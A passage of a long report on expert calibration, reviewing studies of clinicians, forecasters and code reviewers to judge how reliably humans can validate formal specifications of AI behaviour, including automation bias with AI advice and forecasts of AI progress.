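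The proof ruled out some errors in the statement. If someone had forgotten to exclude the negative even integers, the statement would have been false and could not have been proved. Readers therefore mainly had to check that the statement was not too weak. They had more to check in the generalized version of the hypothesis, which Alpöge also proved. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a clause-by-clause reading, explains that three lines of that statement were new.

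People rarely have a precise, agreed statement of how an AI should behave. Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis meant long before anyone wrote it in Lean, so reviewers were comparing one precise statement with another. An engineer who formalizes "watch out for nearby cyclists" has to decide what counts as nearby and what watching out involves. Two careful engineers could make different choices without either being wrong. Tools that translate specifications back into English can help a reviewer see which choice an engineer made, but not whether it was the right one.

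Even among CLEVER's small tasks, the audit found 13 whose reference specification was sound but whose English description had other defensible readings. One task asks for a point where a polynomial equals zero and doesn't mention a tolerance. The reference accepts any point where the polynomial is within a millionth of zero, while the AI agents' specifications required an exact zero.

The terms in a specification of AI behavior may also depend on other software. In practice, a rule about cyclists applies to whatever the vision system classifies as a cyclist, so a proof would have to assume that this classification is correct, much as the distributed systems' proofs assumed a reliable network. Some rules are easier to state, such as one that forbids an AI agent to change any file outside a given folder. Operating systems already define files and folders, so a reviewer could check a formal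 version of this rule with some confidence, but an agent could obey it and still fill the folder with wrong results.

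## Studies of clinicians' accuracy and confidence

Medical researchers have often collected confidence ratings, which the audits of specifications lack. A biopsy or an autopsy can establish what was wrong with a patient, and teaching hospitals have people at every stage of training who can judge the same cases.

### Students, residents and faculty

*Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) compared 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents (doctors still in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists. Each participant read summaries of nine difficult cases from a set of 36 and listed possible diagnoses. An answer counted as correct if the true diagnosis was anywhere on the list. The researchers asked participants how likely they would be to seek help with each case, and treated reluctance to do so as confidence. They did not ask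 for probabilities.

*You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005) reports that residents diagnosed 44% of their cases correctly and faculty 50%. The overall figure for students, residents and faculty was 40%, which implies about 26% for students. Confidence was counted as matching correctness when a participant was either confident and right or unsure and wrong. This happened in 78% of the students' cases, 63% of the residents' and 64% of the faculty's. Charles Friedman attributed the students' higher rate to their knowing that the cases were too hard for them. Someone who is usually wrong and usually asks for help will have a high match rate even if they can't tell which of their diagnoses are right.

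When confidence and correctness did not match, the participant was confident but wrong in 25% of the students' cases, 41% of the residents' and 36% of the faculty's. Combining these percentages gives a rough picture of each group's confidence:

| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26% | 44% | 50% |
| Confident, when correct | 37% | 50% | 54% |
| Confident, when wrong | 7% | 27% | 26% |
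| Resolution (area under the curve) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Resolution was almost the same in all three groups. Senior doctors were right more often, but they were also more willing to rely on their own answers, including the wrong ones. When their diagnosis was wrong, faculty were more than three times as likely as students to be confident in it. If knowledge exposes errors, we would expect faculty to be less confident than students when wrong, especially as their errors were presumably concentrated on the harder cases.

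The question about seeking help makes this evidence weaker than it looks. Students are used to asking for help, while a professor may hesitate for reasons unrelated to certainty. A doctor who lists the correct diagnosis third also has good reason to consult someone, but the study counts that doctor as underconfident.

### Hard cases and extra information

In 2013 Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American general internists four case descriptions, two easier and two harder. Each case unfolded in stages, from the patient's history to definitive test results, and the doctors rated their confidence from 0 to 10 along the way. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4.

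This is an extreme case of the hard-easy effect. On any sensible reading of the scale, 6.4 out of 10 is too high a confidence rating for doctors who were right one time in seventeen. Confidence also affected testing, with more confident doctors requesting fewer additional tests.

*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave clinicians information about a single patient in several installments. Their confidence rose substantially with each installment, but their accuracy improved only modestly. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a specification, then the design documents, then the test reports could become more confident without learning much about whether the specification is right.

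### Where training seems to help

Dermatology provides better evidence that training improves self-knowledge. *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 medical students, 31 dermatology residents and 24 board-certified dermatologists on 50 photographs of skin conditions. The participants chose among three diagnoses, gave their confidence as a percentage from 33 to 100, and then chose a next step (nothing, tests, a consultation or treatment). Unlike the five-point scale in the robot-game experiment, percentages measure how overconfident participants are.

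| | Students | Residents | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 14.8 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Resolution (gamma) | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Link between confidence and next step (gamma) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

Gamma is a correlation that depends only on rank order. If a participant gives one right answer and one wrong answer with different levels of confidence, a gamma of 0.35 means that the right answer has the higher confidence about 68% of the time. The students' gamma of 0.07 means that it does so about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

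Residents were less overconfident than students and better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (resolution). Residents and dermatologists did not differ significantly in accuracy, overconfidence or resolution, though the difference in resolution only just fell short of significance and may be real. Similarly, in Vinter and colleagues' model of Z users, nearly all of the benefit came between "novice" and "proficient".

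The dermatologists did follow their stated confidence much more closely than the residents did when choosing between doing nothing and taking some action. Perhaps experience at this stage does more to build the habit of acting on doubt than to make clinicians better at sensing it.

The study required participants to vary their confidence ratings, which may have affected its results by excluding anyone who, like reviewer B in the earlier example, states the same confidence every time. The students' lower accuracy would also have reduced their resolution somewhat.

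Friedman's students seemed to know that the cases were too hard for them, while the dermatology students were about as confident as the residents. The answer format may explain the difference. A student who has to come up with a diagnosis notices when none comes to mind, but when three are listed on the screen, one will usually look plausible. Validating a specification is more like choosing from a list, because "valid" is always available as an answer and requires no further explanation.

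Other studies suggest that clinicians' confidence is often informative about their accuracy. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a study of facial melanoma, high-confidence diagnoses were correct 75.9% to 79.9% of the time across four experience groups. A confident diagnosis from a junior participant was therefore about as likely to be correct as one from a senior. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, 113 internal medicine residents were more confident when they were right, with an effect size d_z (calculated as before) of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the novices in the robot game.

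Doctors can also be underconfident. Anesthesiology residents in *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* answered 80.9% of the questions on a 13-item test correctly but marked only 64.2% of their answers as confident. The confident answers were right 90.8% of the time and the others 63.3%. That is good resolution, but half the residents made at least one confident error.

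Seniority can also be a poor guide to skill. *Survey of practitioners' competency for diagnosis of acute diseases* reports that general practitioners who had graduated longer ago did worse at reading chest X-rays (r = −0.44). An organization that picks reviewers by years in the field may therefore select for confidence more than accuracy.

### Certain diagnoses at autopsy

Written cases leave out much of what doctors normally know about their patients. Autopsies test diagnoses that doctors made while treating real people. *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (Podbregar, Voga and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 126 patients who died in one hospital's intensive care unit and had an autopsy. It used the medical records to divide the diagnoses into three levels of certainty.

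| Certainty before death | Autopsy fully confirmed the diagnosis | Autopsy found something that would probably have changed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.3% | 8.7% |
| Minor doubt | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Major doubt | 34.2% | 10.5% |

Even when clinicians were completely certain of a diagnosis, autopsies found another active disease in about two in five patients. The journal version, *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?* (2001), concluded that no level of certainty could predict the autopsy findings.

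That conclusion is too strong. Completely certain diagnoses were fully confirmed much more often than the others, and although the researchers report no significant difference, a standard chi-squared test on the counts implied by these percentages gives a p-value of about 0.03. The conclusion is easier to defend for the errors that mattered most, where the rates are nearly equal. But there were only 12 such errors, five of them among the completely certain diagnoses, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

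The figures also don't measure how accurate doctors generally are when they are certain of a diagnosis. The study included only patients who had died, and a correct diagnosis improves the chance of survival. Fewer than half of the patients who died had an autopsy, and doctors were more likely to order one when they were unsure.

If doctors mainly investigate the deaths they are unsure about, they will rarely discover that a diagnosis they felt sure of was wrong. *Death certification* compared 742 autopsies from 1975 with 833 from 1984 and found that clinicians had become more certain of the underlying cause of death, almost entirely because they were more certain about circulatory diseases. The number of wrong diagnoses remained high, but the clinicians had become less interested in autopsies. Engineers might likewise recheck only the specifications that worry them and never learn how often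 the others are wrong.

### Clinicians checking an AI's answer

Doctors increasingly see an AI's suggestion before they settle on a diagnosis, so their task is much like validating an AI's output. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The experience levels below come from *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

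| Average experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal when the AI was wrong, though even the most experienced readers misclassified more than half of those mammograms. When the AI was right, the three groups' accuracy differed by at most three percentage points. A hospital whose AI is right 99% of the time would therefore see almost no difference in overall accuracy between its junior and senior readers, and would have trouble identifying who could reliably catch the AI's errors.

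Dratsch and colleagues also found that the least experienced readers were less confident in their ratings than the other two groups. When the AI was wrong, though, the middle group was only five percentage points more accurate than the least experienced. The results are averages over many mammograms, so we can't tell from them whether readers were less confident when they followed wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. However, two other experiments had similar results. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined the same brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to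 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each group had 30 readings per condition, so chance could explain part of the difference.

The other experiment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested radiology residents on breast images. Misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on cancers, but the accuracy of advanced residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging stayed about the same. Either the rotation or the extra years of training could explain the difference. If the rotation was responsible, practice at the task protects people, and a logician who has never practiced validation shouldn't expect the same protection.

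*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring et al., 2024) seems at first to contradict these results. In the study, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from a reference probability, which they call calibration, although it also reflects accuracy. AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

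Radiologists' skill without AI also did not predict who would benefit from it, though the more accurate radiologists usually remained more accurate with AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, the weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more from AI, because anyone who had been unlucky without it tended to improve the next time. When they used separate cases for the two measurements, the link was no longer significant.

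The chest X-ray study and the mammography experiment probably conflict less than they appear to. The chest X-ray AI was within 20 points of the reference probability for 176,130 of the estimates and off by more than 80 points for only 371. On those 371, its advice increased the radiologists' error by about 17 points on average. A radiologist's average benefit from the AI therefore depends almost entirely on how they respond to good advice, and radiologists with similar averages could differ greatly in how well they resist rare bad advice.

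### Flawed advice from language models

Recent trials have tested whether doctors notice errors in language models' advice, which is fluent and often includes reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

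The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The second group still had sound advice on three cases, so the harm on the other three was probably greater than the average difference. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT at all. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it clearly didn't stop flawed advice from lowering scores.

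In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on the ratings of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light directed attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong, which partly substituted for the physicians' own ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones (resolution).

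Both trials mainly measured diagnostic performance, not confidence. A small Japanese study, *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, comes closer to measuring the skill that validation requires. Ten physicians judged, case by case, whether to trust a diagnostic AI's output, and 123 of their 200 judgments were right. Their own diagnoses were correct in 54.5% of the cases where they had judged the AI correctly and in 20.8% of the others. But making this judgment did not improve their overall accuracy, which was 41.5%, compared with 46% for ten physicians who were not asked to make it.

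Experience also seems to raise confidence in this setting. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, the more experienced optometrists were significantly more confident in their diagnoses (p = 0.012).

Physicians may be less easily influenced by AI in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some patients used a chatbot before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not reliably tell from the physicians' notes which patients had used it, so the physicians were probably not copying its assessments. However, the researchers did not plant errors, and the similarity of the notes doesn't show whether a physician would have caught one.

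### From patients to specifications

Specification reviewers are probably worse than clinicians at judging their own accuracy. A radiologist sees thousands of similar images and sometimes learns from a biopsy what was there, so radiology meets at least some of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition. A specification reviewer sees far fewer cases, each for a somewhat different system, and seldom finds out which approvals were mistakes. Even medicine may not provide enough feedback. *Diagnostic Error* (Graber and Berner, eds., 2008), a collection on overconfidence among physicians, stresses the need for more systematic feedback.

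The tasks also differ in what a person sees. A radiologist who misses a tumor has at least seen the image, and something in it may have raised a doubt, whereas a reviewer who approves the flawed grid-game specification may never have pictured the losing path. Long formulas are among the hardest outputs to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

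Because the AI in these trials erred so often, the results could overstate or understate the risk in practice. Someone who sees three bad recommendations out of six has a good chance of becoming suspicious, while someone whose AI is nearly always right may stop checking and so be more likely to accept any particular error. But rare errors also do less harm in total, so a hospital or an engineering team with a good system would probably see a drop in performance of less than 14 points.

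In other ways, the clinical results are too pessimistic a guide to how well people review formulas. Researchers deliberately choose difficult cases, and Friedman's summaries often left out the biopsy or scan that would have revealed the diagnosis. Doctors using these summaries have to guess at facts they can't observe, whereas everything a formula permits follows from the formula itself. A reviewer can study the formula for several days, run simulations, or have software search for permitted behavior that looks wrong.

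These advantages help much less when the reviewer has to decide whether the permitted behavior is what people want. There is no laboratory test for how much room a robot should give a cyclist, as there is for a mole that a doctor is unsure about.

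## Track records of expert forecasters

Forecasters state probabilities that anyone can later score against what happened, a test that specification reviewers rarely face. Researchers have collected these scores for decades, so forecasting has the longest records of how well professionals' confidence matches their accuracy.

### Weather forecasters

The US National Weather Service began including a probability of rain in its public forecasts in 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, drew on such forecasts and on experiments, and concluded that weather forecasters can state probabilities "in a reliable manner", which in meteorology means that the probabilities are well calibrated.

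The conclusion also applies to forecasts of daily high and low temperatures. A forecaster can give a range and the probability that the temperature will fall inside it, which Murphy and Winkler call a credible interval in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974). If a forecaster gives each range a 75% probability, about three out of four temperatures should fall inside their ranges.

The weather forecasters' record shows that professionals can learn to quantify their uncertainty accurately, although good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful.

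In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) add racetrack bettors to the well-calibrated groups that get prompt feedback, which include the bridge players mentioned earlier.

### Political experts

Political experts did much worse. During the Cold War, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that renowned experts on Soviet intentions contradicted one another and ignored counterarguments. He spent about 20 years collecting forecasts from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years of experience in their specialties, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

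The journalist David Epstein, in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), puts the total at 82,361 probability estimates, while Long Now (2007) gives 28,000 forecasts. The figures are compatible because each question typically had three possible outcomes, and experts estimated the probability of each. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of whether a government will lose strength, stay as it is or gain strength at the next election.

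Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that his major finding was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident". According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he had asked them about events inside and outside their own fields to see what specialist knowledge added. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that it added more to confidence than to accuracy. The feeling-of-expertise account predicts that expertise in formal methods will also add more to confidence than to accuracy.

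The experts also did worse than a simple rule predicting that the recent past would continue, and much worse than statistical models. Similarly, in the robot-game experiment, answering "valid" every time would have earned a higher score than the average participant's. Both groups had detailed information about each case, yet did worse than a rule that ignored it.

Tetlock found that the better forecasters among his experts differed from the rest mainly in how they reasoned. He called those who apply one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and those who piece together many bits of sometimes conflicting information foxes. Foxes are more willing to change their minds, remember more of their past mistakes, and more often see the case for opposing outcomes. They were better calibrated than hedgehogs and better at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not, a skill similar to resolution.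 CXO Advisory, summarizing the book for investors, adds that hedgehogs with expert knowledge were notably weak at long-term forecasts, perhaps because knowing more made them less flexible.

A specification reviewer who has found one winning plan also needs to see the case for the opposite outcome. But Tetlock didn't assign his experts to think like foxes, so his study can't show that adopting the habit would improve anyone's judgment.

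### Training people to forecast

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, tested whether people can learn to forecast better. It entered a two-year tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Questions included whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 people to different kinds of training and different ways of working. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree, but they came from a wide range of fields.

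The most effective training, in probability, took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from a reference class (how often similar events have happened), to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, and to watch for overconfidence. Some people then worked alone, while others worked in online teams where they could share information and criticize each other's reasoning. The average Brier scores below are for forecasts made at different stages of a question's life:

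| First year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The scores use Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, on which someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. In the middle two weeks, training cut the score of people working alone by 10%, and training and teamwork together cut it by 25%. On such questions, someone who always gave the correct answer a 55% chance would score about 0.40, and someone who always gave it a 61% chance would score about 0.30. The gain is modest, but it is large considering that the intervention was 45 minutes of training and a website.

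Teams may not have benefited only from discussion, because their members also had extra lessons in working together. In the second year, training again helped people who worked alone, by 0.02 to 0.04, but trained and untrained teams both ended at 0.16.

Training improved both calibration and resolution, though the statistical evidence was stronger for resolution. Forecasters in every group were still somewhat overconfident, especially when they were certain. Forecasts of 100% made soon after a question opened were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made shortly before it closed. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to forecasters not updating their forecasts. An engineer's sign-off can become wrong in the same way if nobody revisits it when the system or its environment changes.

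After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into five teams of twelve. In the second year these teams scored 0.25, 0.19 and 0.07 at the three stages, far better than anyone else, and beat other groups on both calibration and resolution. Luck can't explain this, because lucky people would have fallen back toward the average. But the superforecasters also made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, so their results reflect effort and strong teammates as well as talent.

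*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which analyzed 743 of the forecasters, lists political knowledge among the main predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability and open-mindedness. But the probability training contained no political facts and still made people more accurate, so forecasting is partly a separate skill. A course in temporal logic is more like political knowledge than like probability training. Students learn what the operator "until" means, but they don't usually learn how often approved specifications turn out to be wrong, or practice estimating probabilities and checking them against outcomes.

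### Experts and superforecasters on AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress test both kinds of skill on a fast-changing subject. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Four concerned AI: scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY), and whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

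| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters expected less than the experts. Better language models raised all the scores together, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the four outcomes had been independent, the forecasts would have implied that the chance of all four occurring was about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. If the outcomes had been linked as closely as possible, the chance of all four would have equaled the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

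The experts may have done better on AI because they expected faster technological progress in general, rather than because they knew the subject. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but neither group's individual forecasters beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended current trends.

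The Institute now runs a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best AI model would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five, but the error fits a longer pattern.

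In the next spring's survey, experts and superforecasters predicted how long a software task AI models would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median answers of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. A model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. The superforecasters had also become more optimistic than the experts about the next milestone, eight-hour tasks, with a median date of 2028 rather than 2030. They had misjudged AI more badly than the experts in 2022, but they seem to have changed their minds more since then.

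Mathematics produced the largest errors. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040, which is only about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant. According to Todd, AI produced a solution to one of these problems in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis described earlier settled another in November.

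One low forecast doesn't show that a person is poorly calibrated, because reality should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's median about half the time. The run of errors in the same direction is stronger evidence, but a few groups overestimated progress instead. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described very rapid progress. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress on its numerical measures was about 65% as fast, and later revised the figure to 75%. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic, and that developments they expected in six months took six to 18.

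Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers or outside the field. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for two of five benchmarks, including a very hard mathematics test where they predicted 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. They were too high on one coding benchmark and too low on cybersecurity, where they expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. They also predicted $16 billion in annual revenue for three leading AI companies, about half the actual figure. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her January 2026 software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative" a month later.

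AI systems now rival the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one system outranks superforecasters even on questions from prediction markets, which often call for judgment about unusual events. In a separate contest, ten professional forecasters finished barely ahead of a team of the ten best AI bots, and Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Both comparisons used forecasting scores, so no one had to weigh the forecasters' credentials.

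### Which forecasters specification reviewers resemble

Weather forecasters and bridge players state probabilities or face clear bets on many similar questions, and they soon learn how they did. The Good Judgment Project gave its volunteers some of the same advantages by training them and showing them their scores. The AI forecasters answered numerical questions, and many had excellent track records, but the pace of change had shifted, which made the past a less reliable guide. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one.

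Specification reviewers mostly resemble Tetlock's political experts. They are trained in their subject, they seldom give probabilities, and nobody tracks their accuracy. Like the AI forecasters, a reviewer who moves to a very different AI system may find that experience with older systems no longer applies.

In one respect, though, reviewers have an easier task than any forecaster, because a reviewer who checks a formula thoroughly enough won't be surprised by what it permits. In December 2011 a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, which made the answer to one tournament question "yes". No amount of skill could have revealed the killing in advance. The best forecasters had given a "yes" about a 20% chance at first and less as time passed, and trained teams did worse on the question than untrained people working alone.

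A reviewer with the tournament's training would first ask how often similar specifications had turned out to be wrong. The audits of Lean benchmarks found wrong specifications in about half of CLEVER but only about 3% of VERINA's tasks, although both benchmarks consist of small programming tasks. A reviewer who started from the wrong rate would be badly calibrated before reading any formulas. For a new kind of AI system, there may be no audited specifications from which to estimate a rate.

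Combining several people's probabilities reduces some errors. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But a median cancels errors only when they are in different directions, and most of the forecasters erred in the same direction on AI. Combining reviewers' probabilities likewise would not correct a misconception they share, such as a misreading of "until".

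## Studies of programmers reviewing code

Before a software team accepts a change, another programmer usually reads it. Code review is probably the closest established practice to validating specifications, because the reviewer reads something written in a precise notation and decides whether it is safe to use. Researchers can plant flaws in the code beforehand, so they know what reviewers should find, which they don't know when people review real specifications.

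### Searching for planted vulnerabilities

In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known security vulnerabilities of three common types. Nobody found all seven, and developers with more experience were not necessarily more accurate.

Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Differences in how readily they reported doubts could explain this. Suppose two reviewers notice the same ten suspicious passages, four of which contain real flaws. One reports all ten, while the other reports only the three that seem most certain, two of which are real. The first reviewer reports twice as many real flaws without being any more perceptive. The number of flaws a reviewer reports reflects both ability and willingness to report a doubt. Ratings of how confident each reviewer was that each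 passage was flawed would help separate the two.

Reviewers routinely miss a large share of errors. In *Thinking is Bad*, a review of research on human error, Panko (2008) estimates that people working alone find 40% to 60% of the errors in software, and groups find 70% to 80%. In spreadsheets, inspectors catch at least 85% of typing slips and about half of faulty formulas, but almost none of the errors in the overall model, such as omissions. These figures are rough, but they suggest that reviewers are worst at noticing what is absent, like the missing condition in CLEVER's Problem 72.

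A missing check is easier to notice if it leaves a familiar pattern in the code. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' vacations. They did not mention security. The code had two versions, and neither properly checked what a user had typed. One put the input straight into a database query, so an attacker could type part of a command and have the database run it. This is SQL injection, a well-known vulnerability. The other accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one.

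| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found after a warning, among those who had missed it | 13 of 28 (46%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |

The two groups were about equally good at finding an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted, so a difference in effort is unlikely to explain the gap.

The warning told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind. Many of those who then found the SQL injection said they had needed a reminder to think about security. A few said they had noticed it the first time but weren't sure it was a problem. Most people who missed the unchecked number still couldn't find it after the warning, and some thought the ordinary bug was the vulnerability. The experiment had no group that reviewed the code twice without a warning, so some of the improvement may have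 come from a second look.

### Experience in general and familiarity with a flaw

How often people reviewed code and whether they actively considered vulnerabilities when writing it significantly predicted who found the vulnerability in the first review, but years of professional experience did not.

This is weaker evidence against experience than it seems. Braz and colleagues included more than 20 characteristics in one statistical model, but only 66 people had found a vulnerability, so the model could easily miss a real effect. The model also controlled for security habits and knowledge. If years of work help people mainly by teaching them those habits, that benefit would appear in the model as an effect of the habits rather than of experience. Still, the result suggests that an employer would learn more by asking what candidates look for when they review code than by asking how long they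 have worked.

Votipka came to a similar view in a dissertation on how people discover vulnerabilities. Experts and non-experts followed the same process, but experts had more varied security experience to draw on. Someone who has seen a certain flaw before knows what to look for. *Less is More* (2022) gives a small example from preparations for another review experiment. Two security engineers read the code without knowing that it contained two planted vulnerabilities, and each found both. We would expect this result if familiarity with types of flaws matters, but two people are too few to establish a detection rate, and the flaws came from a well-known list of security risks.

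Programmers without that background may not look for security flaws at all. *Influences of developers' perspectives on their engagement with security in code* reports an experiment in which 124 freelance developers' attention to security was intermittent and varied in focus.

Training in formal methods makes people familiar with a notation, which is more like years of programming in Java than years of hunting for vulnerabilities. A logician who has studied many failed specifications would also know some typical flaws, such as a safety rule that expires too early or a requirement that a useless program can meet. The code experiments give some reason to expect knowledge of typical flaws to help reviewers more than familiarity with a notation. None of the experiments measured whether this knowledge also makes reviewers' confidence more informative.

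### Overconfidence in spreadsheets

Some research on spreadsheets has measured confidence as well as errors. In 1987 Brown and Gould had nine highly experienced developers each build three spreadsheets from written problems. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% contained errors, and every developer made at least one. Yet on average the developers said they were "quite confident" that their work was accurate.

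In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2003) points out that "quite confident" was only the fourth of five points on the scale and might have meant moderate confidence. He therefore asked 80 business students, working alone or in groups of three, to build a spreadsheet and then estimate the probability that it contained an error.

| | Expected chance of an error | Spreadsheets with errors |
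|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 18% | 86% |
| Groups of three | 13% | 27% |

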